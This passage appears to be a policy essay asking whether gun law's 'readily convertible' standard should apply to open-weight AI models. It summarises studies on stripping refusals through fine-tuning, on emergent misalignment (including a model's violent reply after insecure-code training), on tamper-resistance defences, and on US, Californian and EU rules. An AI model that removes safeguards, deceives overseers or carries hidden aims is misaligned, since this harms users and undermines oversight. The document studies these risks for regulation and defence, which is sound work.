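In May 2026 the Financial Times removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. ATF's tester took 21 minutes to build the "Buy Build Shoot" pistol kit. The newspaper and Alice, an AI security company, found that altered models responded to requests about biological weapons, malware and child exploitation. The developer of the program the newspaper used said people had made more than 3,500 altered models with it and users had downloaded them 13 million times. He had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

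The developer has an incentive to report large numbers, and 13 million downloads could come from far fewer people. But a separate count also shows rapid growth. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports that Hugging Face, a site where people share models, listed over 6,000 models altered with the same technique, up from about 600 in 2024. Someone who wants a model without refusals can therefore download one that somebody else has already converted.

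Removing a model's safeguards used to take more skill. In 2023 specialist researchers did it to a commercial model with ten training examples and a few dollars' worth of fine-tuning. Another team of specialists cut the refusal rate of a model with 70 billion parameters to roughly 1% for less than $200, according to CTC Sentinel (2026), a counter-terrorism journal. Alice's chief executive told Michigan Public that the job once required a senior data scientist, but that anyone with internet access and a $400 laptop can now do it. Such a laptop is presumably powerful enough only for small models.

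Tampering that removes a model's refusals may also weaken its abilities, which would make it less dangerous. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) therefore counted an attempt only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning. It tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, and rated their answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how fully they complied and how specific and convincing they were. Every model exceeded 0.74 under at least one kind of tampering. In smaller trials, models with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters reached 0.88 and 0.93.

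The limit on lost ability mattered, because when the researchers dropped it and maximised only the harm score, one model's result on the general test fell from 59% to 18%. A model in that state might comply with any request and still be of little use to a criminal.

Less is known about the very largest models. CTC Sentinel describes removing refusals at that scale as uncertain and often damaging to performance, although researchers have done it with Kimi K2, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters. Hardly anyone could run a 2.8-trillion-parameter model at home, but a company with enough computers could run an altered copy and sell access to customers who would need only an account.

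The same article reports a pilot test of 27 models on requests related to terrorism. Two altered models complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Only 57% of all responses in the pilot were full refusals, so the other models were not especially safe either. Conversion therefore makes less difference to a model whose safeguards were already weak.

### Emergent misalignment

Jan Betley and colleagues reported emergent misalignment in 2025, and *Nature* published their paper in January 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on data that Wang and colleagues describe as 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained security flaws. Nothing in the data concerned harming people or seizing power, but the model's answers afterwards expressed a wish to do both. As a control, Betley's team fine-tuned the same model on secure code, and it did not become misaligned. The model trained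 on insecure code had a misalignment rate of 20% on eight questions the team had picked because the answers were interesting, and 6% on 48 questions the team had fixed in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models, training each open-weight model twice on secure code and twice on insecure code. One prompt was an unfinished sentence about what the speaker would do to someone who had betrayed their trust. DeepSeek-V3.1, a large Chinese model, completed it with "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but after training on insecure code it described making the person beg for their life and then shooting them.

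GPT-4o became misaligned again, but only two of the open models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, did so in both training runs. Three others became misaligned in only one run. Someone who tried the original experiment on a randomly chosen open model would probably fail to make it misaligned.

Different training data can change that result. Schreiber and Goldstein cite earlier work in which a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters showed no misalignment after training on insecure code, but about 42% after training on bad medical advice. Wang and colleagues also found that bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance misaligned GPT-4o more than insecure code did. Mild misalignment appeared when a quarter of the health advice was wrong, or when three quarters of the code examples were bad. Rewarding OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers had a similar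 effect.

The change to the model can also be very small. Wang and colleagues describe work by another team that, in the most extreme case, limited fine-tuning to a minimal adjustment of one of the model's many tables of numbers. That team found that a 14-billion-parameter model could give misaligned answers 40% of the time while 99% of its answers remained coherent.

In the broadest comparison, from November 2026, Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets and scored the change on their scale from 0 (none) to 1 (the worst possible result). Ministral-3-14B scored 0.565 and Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.306. The two newest models changed least, with the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 scoring 0.079 and Qwen3.8-27B scoring 0.001. Ministral also lost almost seven percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its apparent misalignment may be incompetence.

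Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible to misalignment, while a newer study by Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the largest model in the newer study had 70 billion parameters, far below the size at which Schreiber and Goldstein saw consistent misalignment from insecure code. Training on insecure code also produced an average misalignment rate of zero across the newer study's models on the eight standard questions.

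Gemma 4 had a low average score but changed a lot on deception, where it scored 0.425, although the models in the study did badly on the deception tests even before fine-tuning. Qwen3.8-27B barely changed on any behaviour, and its overall rate of misbehaviour went from 13.5% to 13.7%. The researchers checked that the fine-tuning had taken effect. They suspect that their method leaves much of this model's unusual architecture untouched, in which case another method might work better. They ran each combination of model and dataset only once.

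### Reversing and avoiding the damage

Wang and colleagues retrained their misaligned GPT-4o on secure code, and about 120 examples were enough to cut its misalignment rate to 0.1%. Retraining it on correct health advice instead cut the rate to 0.5%. On a wider set of tests, however, some kinds of misbehaviour did not return to their original level.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, are more sceptical. They repeatedly misaligned and realigned models, and found that both changes depended heavily on superficial features of the training data. Once they controlled for answer length, most of the rapid recovery disappeared. A developer who relies on a quick repair should therefore check that it has changed more than the model's style.

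A company that fine-tunes a model for honest purposes can often avoid misalignment by stopping training sooner, but this does not prevent someone from misaligning a model on purpose. In five of the seven training runs that produced misalignment, Schreiber and Goldstein could have stopped before it appeared and kept at least 90% of the skill they were trying to teach.

Someone who only wants a model to misbehave has an easier task than these experiments suggest, because they can train the behaviour directly, as researchers did when they built the 56 models with hidden behaviours for auditors to practise on. The researchers in the experiments above used narrow training data to test whether misbehaviour would spread to other subjects. The misalignment rates they found are therefore poor evidence that a model would resist deliberate misuse.

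### How much retraining can a protected model withstand?

Developers have tried to make refusals survive retraining, with little success. Hossain and colleagues tested several such defences, and none withstood full-strength tampering while leaving the model useful. One lowered a Llama model's worst harm score by 0.12, but it also cut the model's score on a test of general ability from about 45% to about 18%. Another cut a Qwen model's harm score from 0.56 to 0.07 under a deliberately weak attack. The researchers tuned two defences against the weak attack, but under the strong version the harm score was at least 0.82 with either one.

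Filtering the training data is more promising. If a model never learns dangerous facts, removing its refusals can't expose them. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing documents that contained certain biological terms. Their strictest filter discarded about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training without measurably harming the models' other abilities. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

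The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models withstood 10,000 training steps (single adjustments of the weights) on about 300 million tokens (word fragments). Earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps.

Each attempt took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips. That is longer than the eight hours that satisfied the court in Larry Smith's case, but the training can run unattended, whereas a gunsmith has to work the whole time. O'Brien and colleagues did not consider 10,000 training steps very many, since anyone able to run a hundred could cheaply run thousands more. They expected good data to be harder to obtain. The relatively harmless collection of biology texts and test questions they used had cost its makers over $200,000. This resembles the $65,000 machine shop in the museum case, except that other people can copy a dataset for free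 once somebody has released it.

Even without retraining, a filtered model could answer questions on the forbidden subject if it received a document containing the answer. O'Brien and colleagues prevented this with a second safeguard that disrupts how a model processes such material. But none of their defences, alone or combined, worked when a model was both retrained and given such documents.

In October 2026, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues also challenged the main result in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They used the same filtered and unfiltered models, but first altered the filtered one in a way that took little compute and left its answers the same. Within 293 training updates, the altered model reached 69.3% accuracy on its training material, compared with 68.9% for the unfiltered model and 58.5% for the filtered model without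 the alteration.

The researchers concluded that filtering may give little or no protection against retraining. Their results on new questions are less decisive. The filtered model scored 54% and the unfiltered one 60%, with only three runs of each, so filtering may still have some benefit. But a regulator could no longer treat 10,000 steps as a guaranteed minimum, because that figure held only for the attacks that O'Brien and colleagues tried.

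Other teams have strengthened filtering. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that, at 1.8 billion parameters, filtering individual tokens was up to ten times as robust as "unlearning", which tries to erase knowledge from a finished model. The advantage grew with model size. In *DETER* (2026), Glarou and Jaggi combined filtering with repeated training against the unwanted subject while building the model, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. A filtered model with about a billion parameters needed 100,000 tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered one, while one with both protections needed 2.09 million.

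That is a twentyfold improvement, but 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the text the model first trained on. The medical experiments also used models far smaller than today's leading ones. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, the amount of retraining needed rose more than fivefold from the smallest model to the largest. But *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* found that larger filtered models needed less retraining, in proportion to their original training, to recover the missing knowledge. With unlearning, that proportion fell even faster as models grew.

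Filtering training data probably offers little protection against misalignment, since a model that knows no virology can still learn to deceive its users. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity or complying with harmful requests. Nadaf cites a study that tried four versions of the initial training data, none of which prevented emergent misalignment after narrow fine-tuning.

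### Closed models with a fine-tuning service

A company that fine-tunes its own closed model for customers has more ways to defend it. Hossain and colleagues distinguish defences built into a model before release from those that act during fine-tuning or repair the model afterwards. Only a company that controls the fine-tuning can enforce the second kind. It can also test the finished model before the customer uses it.

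These controls can fail. Researchers have removed a closed model's protections through its fine-tuning service, although *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that removing them is far cheaper, and irreversible, when the weights are public. Hossain and colleagues mention researchers who disguised harmful training data to get past a company's filters. Schreiber and Goldstein, who work at a university, misaligned the closed model GPT-4o without holding its weights. Training data made of flawed code looks much less suspicious than a list of harmful requests.

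These experiments do not establish what a service would accept today, because companies can change their checks at any time.

### The eight factors applied

| Factor | Lost refusals | Broad misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Under 10 minutes for Llama 3.3 | 43 training steps in Schreiber and Goldstein's runs, with no time in hours |
| Ease | A free program does most of the work | Unreliable: insecure code misaligned 2 of 12 open models in both runs |
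| Expertise | Little, according to Alice | Ordinary fine-tuning skills, though these studies did not test beginners |
| Equipment | A $400 laptop for small models, far more for the largest | Depends on the size of the model |
| Parts availability | Thousands of models already converted | Researchers have published suitable data and add-on weights |
| Expense | Under $200 for a model with 70 billion parameters in 2023 | No price reported |
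| Scope | Training a small set of added weights did almost as much harm as retraining the whole model, 0.81 against 0.82 in Hossain and colleagues' tests | A minimal change to one table of weights can be enough |
| Feasibility | All 21 models kept at least 90% of their general score | One model was 40% misaligned and 99% coherent, but others lost ability |

Every open-weight model in these tests would count as readily convertible if the misbehavior in question is losing its refusals. The factors seldom all supported the same conclusion in the gun cases, where a quick conversion might need rare parts or a cheap one might take all day. Only the largest models are in real doubt, mainly because of the equipment they need. CTC Sentinel reported in July 2026 that nobody outside the companies knew whether the newest of these would resist retraining.

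Models trained on filtered data can also be retrained to misbehave, because filtering limits what they know but leaves their refusals as easy to remove. A law that defined a converted model by the dangerous help it can give might not cover them, however. A closed model might also not count as readily convertible while its developer's checks are running, but the published experiments are too few and too old to settle this for any current service.

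Some current models might not count as readily convertible to broad misalignment. The case for excluding Qwen3.8-27B is the strongest, and the case for excluding Gemma 4 is weaker because of its result on deception. Gemma 4 lost its refusals within 90 minutes of release, yet most of its other behaviour hardly changed in the tests by Domingues and colleagues, which shows that removing a model's refusals can leave it far from broadly misaligned. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Ministral-3-14B would probably all count as readily convertible.

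Even for Qwen, whether the model counts as readily convertible depends on who has to prove it. If the developer bore the burden of proof, as the rifle's owner did in the M-14 case, it could cite 13 datasets that failed to misalign the model. But each dataset was tried only once, with one fine-tuning method, and none was meant to train the misbehaviour directly.

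## Have AI rules already used an ease-of-modification test?

In October 2023, more than a year before anyone reported emergent misalignment, President Biden signed an order whose definition of dangerous AI models included models that someone could easily modify to become dangerous. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have made developers responsible for altered copies of their models, but the governor vetoed it. Under European Union rules now in force, developers of the most advanced models are expected to build safeguards that withstand retraining.

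### "Easily modified" in Executive Order 14110

Biden's Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), included an ease-of-modification test in its definition of the "dual-use foundation models" it covered. Such a model had to have at least tens of billions of parameters, be trained on broad data, generally without human labelling, and be useful in a wide range of contexts. It also had to be one that "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit, high levels of performance" on tasks that could seriously endanger national security, the economy, or public health or safety. The order's three examples were helping non-experts make or acquire biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception.

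The wording resembles "may readily be converted" in the Gun Control Act. Under the order, models met the definition "even if they are provided to end users with technical safeguards" meant to block access to the models' dangerous abilities. California later treated polymer barriers in Glocks similarly.

Because of the sentence on safeguards, the word "easily" probably mattered little for a model whose only protection was its refusals, since that model already had the dangerous ability. The word mattered more for a model that still needed something else, such as further training in virology, to gain that ability.

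The order did not specify how easy the modification had to be. Its definitions section covers 33 terms but not "easily", and it lists nothing like ATF's eight factors. This gap had little immediate effect, because the order used a number to decide who had to report. Until the Secretary of Commerce set other technical conditions, the reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single calculations), or more than 10²³ if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. A company can estimate that figure before training starts. But the figure doesn't measure ease of modification, so a model trained with fewer operations was exempt no matter how easily someone could have made it dangerous.

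Companies above the threshold had to tell the government about their training plans, who held the model's weights and how the weights were protected. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. These duties are closer to the record-keeping rules for gun makers than to the ban on machine guns.

Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, less than fifteen months after it was issued. In June 2026 he issued Executive Order 14409, which includes some similar tasks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The new order creates a category of "covered frontier models", but its cybersecurity provisions are aimed at voluntary oversight and do not require licensing or approval before release. Because companies can choose whether to take part, the exact boundary of the category matters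 less.

### Altered copies in California's SB 1047

California's bill went further than reporting. Its final text, which the AI legislation database AGORA lists as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. It also covered their "derivatives", which included exact copies, copies combined with other software and some fine-tuned copies.

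Before training such a model, the developer would have had to write a safety protocol explaining how its tests assessed the risks of "post-training modifications". The bill defined these to include fine-tuning, giving the model new tools, and removing safeguards against "hazardous misuse or misbehavior". It would have barred the developer from releasing the model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, the state attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for a later violation.

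Under SB 1047, responsibility for a modification depended on its cost. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3×10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model and took on a developer's duties. Anyone who spent less had no obligations, according to the sponsors' *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The original developer therefore had to consider the cheaper modifications that others might make.

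This is close to an ease-of-conversion test, although the bill did not use the phrase. The $10 million cut-off was high by the standards of gun law. Removing a large model's refusals cost less than $200 in 2023, which is less than one fifty-thousandth of that amount.

The clause on fine-tuned copies was badly worded, though. It covered copies fine-tuned with no more than 3×10²⁵ operations, "the cost of which" exceeded $10 million. On one reading, a copy retrained for $200 was not a derivative, which would have exempted the cheapest conversions. The exemption was probably an accident, because the duty to assess post-training modifications had no minimum cost. But a developer would surely have cited that reading in court.

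Earlier drafts of SB 1047 handled modification differently. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis describes one that counted a "hazardous capability" even if it would appear only after fine-tuning by "third-party experts". That wording specified whose skill counts, which ATF's definition of "readily" leaves open. A later version, quoted in thezvi's *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, did not count a model as a derivative if someone had fine-tuned it with more than 25% of the computing power used to train the original.

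The final bill relied on "reasonable care" and "unreasonable risk" instead. Under that standard, the ease of altering a model would have been one consideration among several. The bill did not count harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere. It also limited some duties, such as maintaining the ability to shut a model down, to copies the developer controlled. The ban on unreasonably risky releases had no such limit, so the publisher of an open-weight model would have had to consider copies it could never recall.

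### What the European Union expects

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* says the Commission will enforce them, including through fines, from August 2, 2026. Models on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

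In guidelines on the Act, the European Commission (2025) took the view that existing or planned safeguards are not a reason to exclude a model from the class, although they count towards the developer's duty to reduce risk. Executive Order 14110 treated safeguards in much the same way. Under the EU rule, nobody has to show that the safeguards are easy to remove.

How easily a model's safeguards can be removed becomes important once the model is in the class. Companies can show that they comply by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Those that sign it promise safeguards that, given how they release the model, are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as harmful fine-tuning or jailbreaking (getting round safeguards with cleverly written prompts). This promise is probably hardest to keep for open-weight models,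 since anyone can fine-tune them. One safeguard the Code suggests is keeping the weights private at first.

The Code also requires a company to put at least as much effort into drawing out a model's dangerous abilities as the relevant criminals could, and it lists fine-tuning as one method. The company must give suitable outside evaluators free access to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is no riskier than one that has already passed. Its report to the EU's AI Office must compare the model's risks with safeguards in place to its risks with its abilities fully drawn out. The company must not release the model if the risks are unacceptable.

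The Code doesn't define "sufficiently robust" by a number of training steps, a price or a level of skill, so it shares the weakness that troubled the Texas judge in ATF's list of factors. A company at least writes its own risk framework in advance and can discuss it with the AI Office, whereas York learned that his Sten copies were machine guns after he had sold them. The Code's requirement is also hard to meet with current methods, as the failed defences in Hossain and colleagues' tests showed, so an open-weight developer would probably have to argue that its model is acceptable even without refusals.

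### When the modifier becomes responsible

Someone who modifies a general-purpose model can take over legal responsibility as its "provider". The European Commission applies this only to modifications that significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rough criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the original model has systemic risk and the modifier cannot find out or estimate its training compute, they can use a third of 10²⁵ operations as the threshold.

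The threshold of 3×10²⁵ operations in California's SB 1047 was 30% of the bill's minimum for a covered model, a proportion similar to the EU's. The Commission reasons that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the systemic risk. This doesn't imply that the provider must foresee every smaller change, but the Code's requirement of robustness against fine-tuning attacks only makes sense if the provider has to consider at least some of them.

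Computing power is a poor guide to how much fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour. Removing a model's refusals or causing emergent misalignment would take far less than a third of the computing power used in the original training. A person who did either to a leading open-weight model and published the result would normally not become its provider, although the systemic risk might have changed significantly. The Commission could still say that such a case meets its broader test, since the one-third figure is only indicative. In its FAQ, however, the Commission describes modifiers as becoming providers only in exceptional circumstances, which it ties to the one-third figure.

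The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. The high threshold is reasonable because a small company that adapts a model to answer questions about its products should not have to assess the risk of biological weapons. But gun law applies to a person who converts a pistol even if the work was quick. Other laws may punish someone who retrains a model to commit a crime, but the AI Act's duties for providers will rarely apply to them.

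The guidelines also help determine who counts as the modifier when a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's service. The Commission suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor. The developer of a closed model would then often remain responsible for the modified models its customers make with the service.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI applied a version of the ease-of-modification test to gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, before releasing them in August 2025. Earlier developers had mostly reported how often the released version of a model refused harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, considered this inadequate because determined attackers would retrain the model first. They therefore retrained the larger gpt-oss model, which has 120 billion parameters, themselves.

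The researchers imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, good training software, specialist data and at least a million dollars for computing, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. This attacker is much more capable than the hobbyist with household tools in the convertible-pistol laws, and a judge would be unlikely to call a million-dollar conversion "ready". OpenAI was asking how dangerous the model could become, so it had reason to assume the attacker would put in a lot of effort.

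The team first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and its scores on general tests stayed about the same. They then trained it further in biology, with access to a web browser, and separately in hacking, on 264 practice challenges.

In biology, retraining made a large difference on some tests. The released model scored zero on one set of questions about biological threats because it refused to answer, while the retrained model scored higher than human experts. The retrained model still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It scored one point higher than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on one of OpenAI's own biology tests, lower on the others, and about the same on a set of outside tests.

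Retraining hardly changed the hacking results. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and the retrained model still managed its time badly and gave up on promising approaches. Neither version could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints.

OpenAI's internal policy has a "High" risk level, which in biology means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained gpt-oss did not reach that level in biology, chemistry or hacking. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss before the extra training. These findings contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

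OpenAI therefore released gpt-oss even after showing that the model's refusals could be removed. The model would have failed a rule that treated loss of refusals as conversion, but it passed because OpenAI judged it by what it could do without them. That seems the more sensible test for dangerous knowledge, since a model that can give a criminal little useful information is not very dangerous even without refusals.

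The comparison with other open models is harder to defend as a general rule. Wallace and colleagues had not retrained the competing models, so if anything they overstated how far gpt-oss exceeded them. But if each developer only has to show that its model is at most slightly more dangerous than the last one, a series of acceptable releases could add up to an unacceptable risk. The researchers recognized this problem and recommended assessing absolute risk as well. They also expected that even small open models might reach the High level if progress continued.

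The test may have underestimated the worst case, because the training sets were fairly small and the team did not add back the biological documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. The filtering may not have mattered much, since gpt-oss did about as well in biology as a similar OpenAI model without the same filtering. OpenAI also set the threshold, did most of the testing and made the decision, although outside groups gave feedback and one helped run biology tests. By contrast, a gun manufacturer that wants a classification has to send its sample to ATF.

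### Dangerous abilities or misaligned conduct?

Most of these provisions deal with what a modified model could do, and fewer with what it would tend to do.

| Rule or test | Status | Dangerous abilities | Misaligned conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Revoked in 2025 | Yes | Only as an ability to evade human control |
| SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Yes | Yes, if it could lead to very serious harm |
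| EU Code of Practice | In use, voluntary | Yes | Yes, mainly as a cause of losing control of a model |
| EU guidelines on modifiers | In use, not binding | Yes | Only if it significantly changes systemic risk |
| OpenAI's test of gpt-oss | Carried out in 2025 | Yes, in biology and hacking | No |

The executive order came closest to covering misalignment when it listed evasion of human control through deception. But it treated deception as a task that a model might perform well. The definition would therefore have covered a model that could deceive its overseers but had no tendency to, and it might have missed one that someone had retrained to act maliciously but clumsily.

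SB 1047 dealt with conduct more directly. Its critical harms included mass casualties or $500 million of damage caused by a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Developers would also have had to report within 72 hours any model that acted without a user's request in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of such a harm. Malicious advice to a single user would not normally have qualified.

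The European Commission's Code lists misalignment with human intent among the tendencies that can create systemic risk, and "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails" among the other sources. Every signatory must assess four risks, one of which is that people lose the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model. But companies must define their risk levels by capabilities and only may add tendencies, so a company could follow the Code without deciding how often a model may misbehave.

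OpenAI did not test whether retraining could make gpt-oss deceptive or hostile to its users. It could have used methods like those of Domingues and colleagues, but it would also have needed a threshold for misaligned conduct, similar to its High level, to decide which results should stop a release.

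## Does the comparison between guns and AI models hold?

Guns often come up in arguments about open-weight models, mostly in disputes over whether bans work. None of the writers below relies on the "readily convertible" standard, so this section's argument from that standard is a reconstruction.

### Guns in the debate over open models

*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) comes closest to making this comparison. MacCarthy wants the US government to test open-weight models as well as closed ones, and to ban those that fail. Opponents reply that a ban would stop only law-abiding users, which MacCarthy likens to the slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. He answers that governments around the world have banned guns anyway, and that this has made the public much safer.

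MacCarthy also responds to the claim that testing an open model is pointless because anyone can remove its safeguards. He thinks the possibility of removal is a poor reason to leave safeguards out. A convertibility test would go further and count the ease of removal against the model.

In Open Forum's *Balance of terror*, David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute criticises Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, for arguing that wide access to advanced AI creates a safe balance of power. Wroe compares this to giving all 8.3 billion people very big guns and hoping that the good ones win, though he grants that AI is more than a weapon and might help with many of humanity's greatest problems. In *The Once And Future Fable #5*, thezvi objects to the gun parallel, arguing that if attackers and defenders have the same model, attackers can do a lot of damage before defenders finish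 patching, so defenders need a better model and need it first.

Gun-rights writers draw the opposite lesson. Open Source Defense's *OSD 384* praises the Second Amendment for its premise that dangerous technology should be decentralised, and argues that people should think about AI the same way. Shooting News Weekly's *The Authoritarian Mind* argues that bans fail for AI as they do for guns. It proposes restricting uses instead, for instance by keeping AI programs away from the controls of dams and power plants.

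These writers disagree about who should have a powerful tool. The convertibility argument is about a product that is acceptable as released but that someone else can change:

1. The law may judge a product by what it can easily become.
2. Some AI models can easily become dangerous.
3. Rules aimed only at the person who converts a model come too late.
4. So ease of conversion should count against the model.

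"Count against" could mean anything from a duty to test the model to a ban on publishing its weights. Harsher consequences need stronger premises to justify them.

### Judging a product by what it can become

Gun law clearly supports the first premise, since Congress has treated starter guns as firearms for decades. But that classification mostly adds paperwork requirements. The state bans on convertible pistols are new, and two federal judges have already disagreed about them.

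A New Jersey law shows that a legislature can apply the idea behind the "readily convertible" standard to digital files. Since 2018 it has been a crime there to give unlicensed residents digital instructions that "may be used" to program a 3D printer to make a gun. Defense Distributed argued that this phrase is too vague, because a file that one programmer can use may be useless to another. Three judges of the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, rejected that argument in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (Krause, 2026). The law depends on whether the file can program the printer, regardless of its other uses or who has it. If that is hard to prove in a particular case, the requirement of proof beyond a reasonable doubt protects the defendant.

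This helps anyone who wants to regulate models for their potential. But New Jersey's test depends only on whether a file can do something, while a convertibility test depends on how easily it can be done. The Texas judge found that second kind of test too vague in ATF's rule on kits.

One objection to the comparison is that AI models have far more uses than guns. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) therefore favours regulating high-risk applications rather than the models themselves. A defender can reply that Glocks also have millions of lawful owners, and three states restricted their sale anyway. But lawmakers do not restrict everything that can be converted into a more dangerous weapon. ATF's rule does not cover an unformed block of metal, and states do not ban ordinary shotguns just because their barrels can be sawn off. The comparison therefore supports only the claim that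 the law may sometimes restrict a product for what it can be converted into, when the end product is dangerous enough and the rule leaves comparable products on sale.

### If every model is convertible

The second premise is true of the loss of refusals, because anyone can use a free program to remove them from an ordinary open-weight model in minutes. But a test that every open model fails does not distinguish careful developers from careless ones. The pistol laws avoid this problem because a hammer-fired pistol passes their test.

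The best reply is to define the dangerous end state more narrowly. If the test is whether retraining can remove a model's refusals, a small model that knows little about viruses or hacking fails it, even though losing its refusals makes it only slightly more dangerous. OpenAI released gpt-oss on roughly this reasoning. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. Models already differ in how easily they become broadly misaligned, since narrow fine-tuning made some of them broadly misaligned and barely changed others.

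This reply may not last. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a blog post from August 2026, reports that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If that forecast is right, a test that applies to any model with dangerous abilities and removable refusals would soon cover every leading open model, and would amount to a ban on releasing them. A legislature that wants such a ban should say so and defend it directly.

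A test that everyone fails could still push developers to invent something that passes. Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training models in modules as one promising way to make open models safer. Glock redesigned its pistol, but it already knew how to build one with a different trigger mechanism, while nobody has yet shown how to make a model's refusals survive determined retraining.

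As an example of the danger, MacCarthy reports that Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a nonprofit, asked an altered Chinese model how to make poliovirus in order to start a pandemic, and it answered. MacCarthy does not say whether the answer would have worked. This matters because a model that confidently gives instructions that don't work has lost its refusals without becoming much more able to cause harm.

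### What use is a misaligned model?

The comparison with guns seems to hold much better for models retrained to stop refusing harmful requests than for models retrained into broad misalignment. Someone who fits a switch to a pistol to make it fire automatically gets a weapon that does what he wants, whereas a broadly misaligned model may deceive even the person who retrained it, so criminals have little reason to want one.

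In the reported cases, people wanted altered models that would obey them. According to Michigan Public, people on X have used such models to make pornography, a person in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used one to research a bombing, and a user of a crime forum advised someone who wanted AI to make scam calls to use a program that removes refusals.

This objection can be answered only in part. The person who misaligns a model need not be the one who uses it. A government or a saboteur could train in a secret loyalty and publish the model as an ordinary assistant, intending to harm its users. Misalignment can also come about by accident, as it did in the Llama model trained on unpopular tastes. And a model altered to be obedient can go beyond complying with dangerous requests to encouraging them. Samuel Hunter, a researcher who studies terrorism, told Michigan Public that some altered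 models cheerfully encourage a user who proposes to build a bomb. He worries about the effect on a person with no other social connection.

The objection is strong against the idea that criminals would use broadly misaligned models as tools, but weak against concerns about models with hidden aims. It also affects the evidence a state would need to defend a law. In *S.W. Daniel*, the Eleventh Circuit considered the likelihood of conversion irrelevant, but Maryland's pistol ban has survived so far partly because the judge accepted that criminals misuse the guns. A law against models that people can misalign would have no comparable record of misuse to support it.

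### When conversion gets cheaper

Tools for retraining models keep improving after a model is released. A model that was too hard to retrain to count as "readily convertible" in 2024 might meet that standard now, even though its weights are the same and its developer has done nothing.

Guns, like AI models, can become easier to convert after they are sold. Glock was selling its pistol before anyone had invented the switch that makes it fire automatically. Lawmakers have usually handled such changes by applying new rules to new products. The law could likewise require a model to pass the conversion test only on the day of release, perhaps with a margin for foreseeable progress in retraining. That would be fair to the developer, but it would leave the model in circulation even if it later became easy to retrain into misalignment.

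By the time an old model becomes easy to convert, defenders should have much better models, which makes conversion less alarming, at least for hacking. Astral Codex Ten puts the best closed models about six months ahead of the best open ones. In biology, a model's danger might not fade much with age. Amodei fears that a capable model could help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while defending against it would take years.

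### Does punishing the converter come too late?

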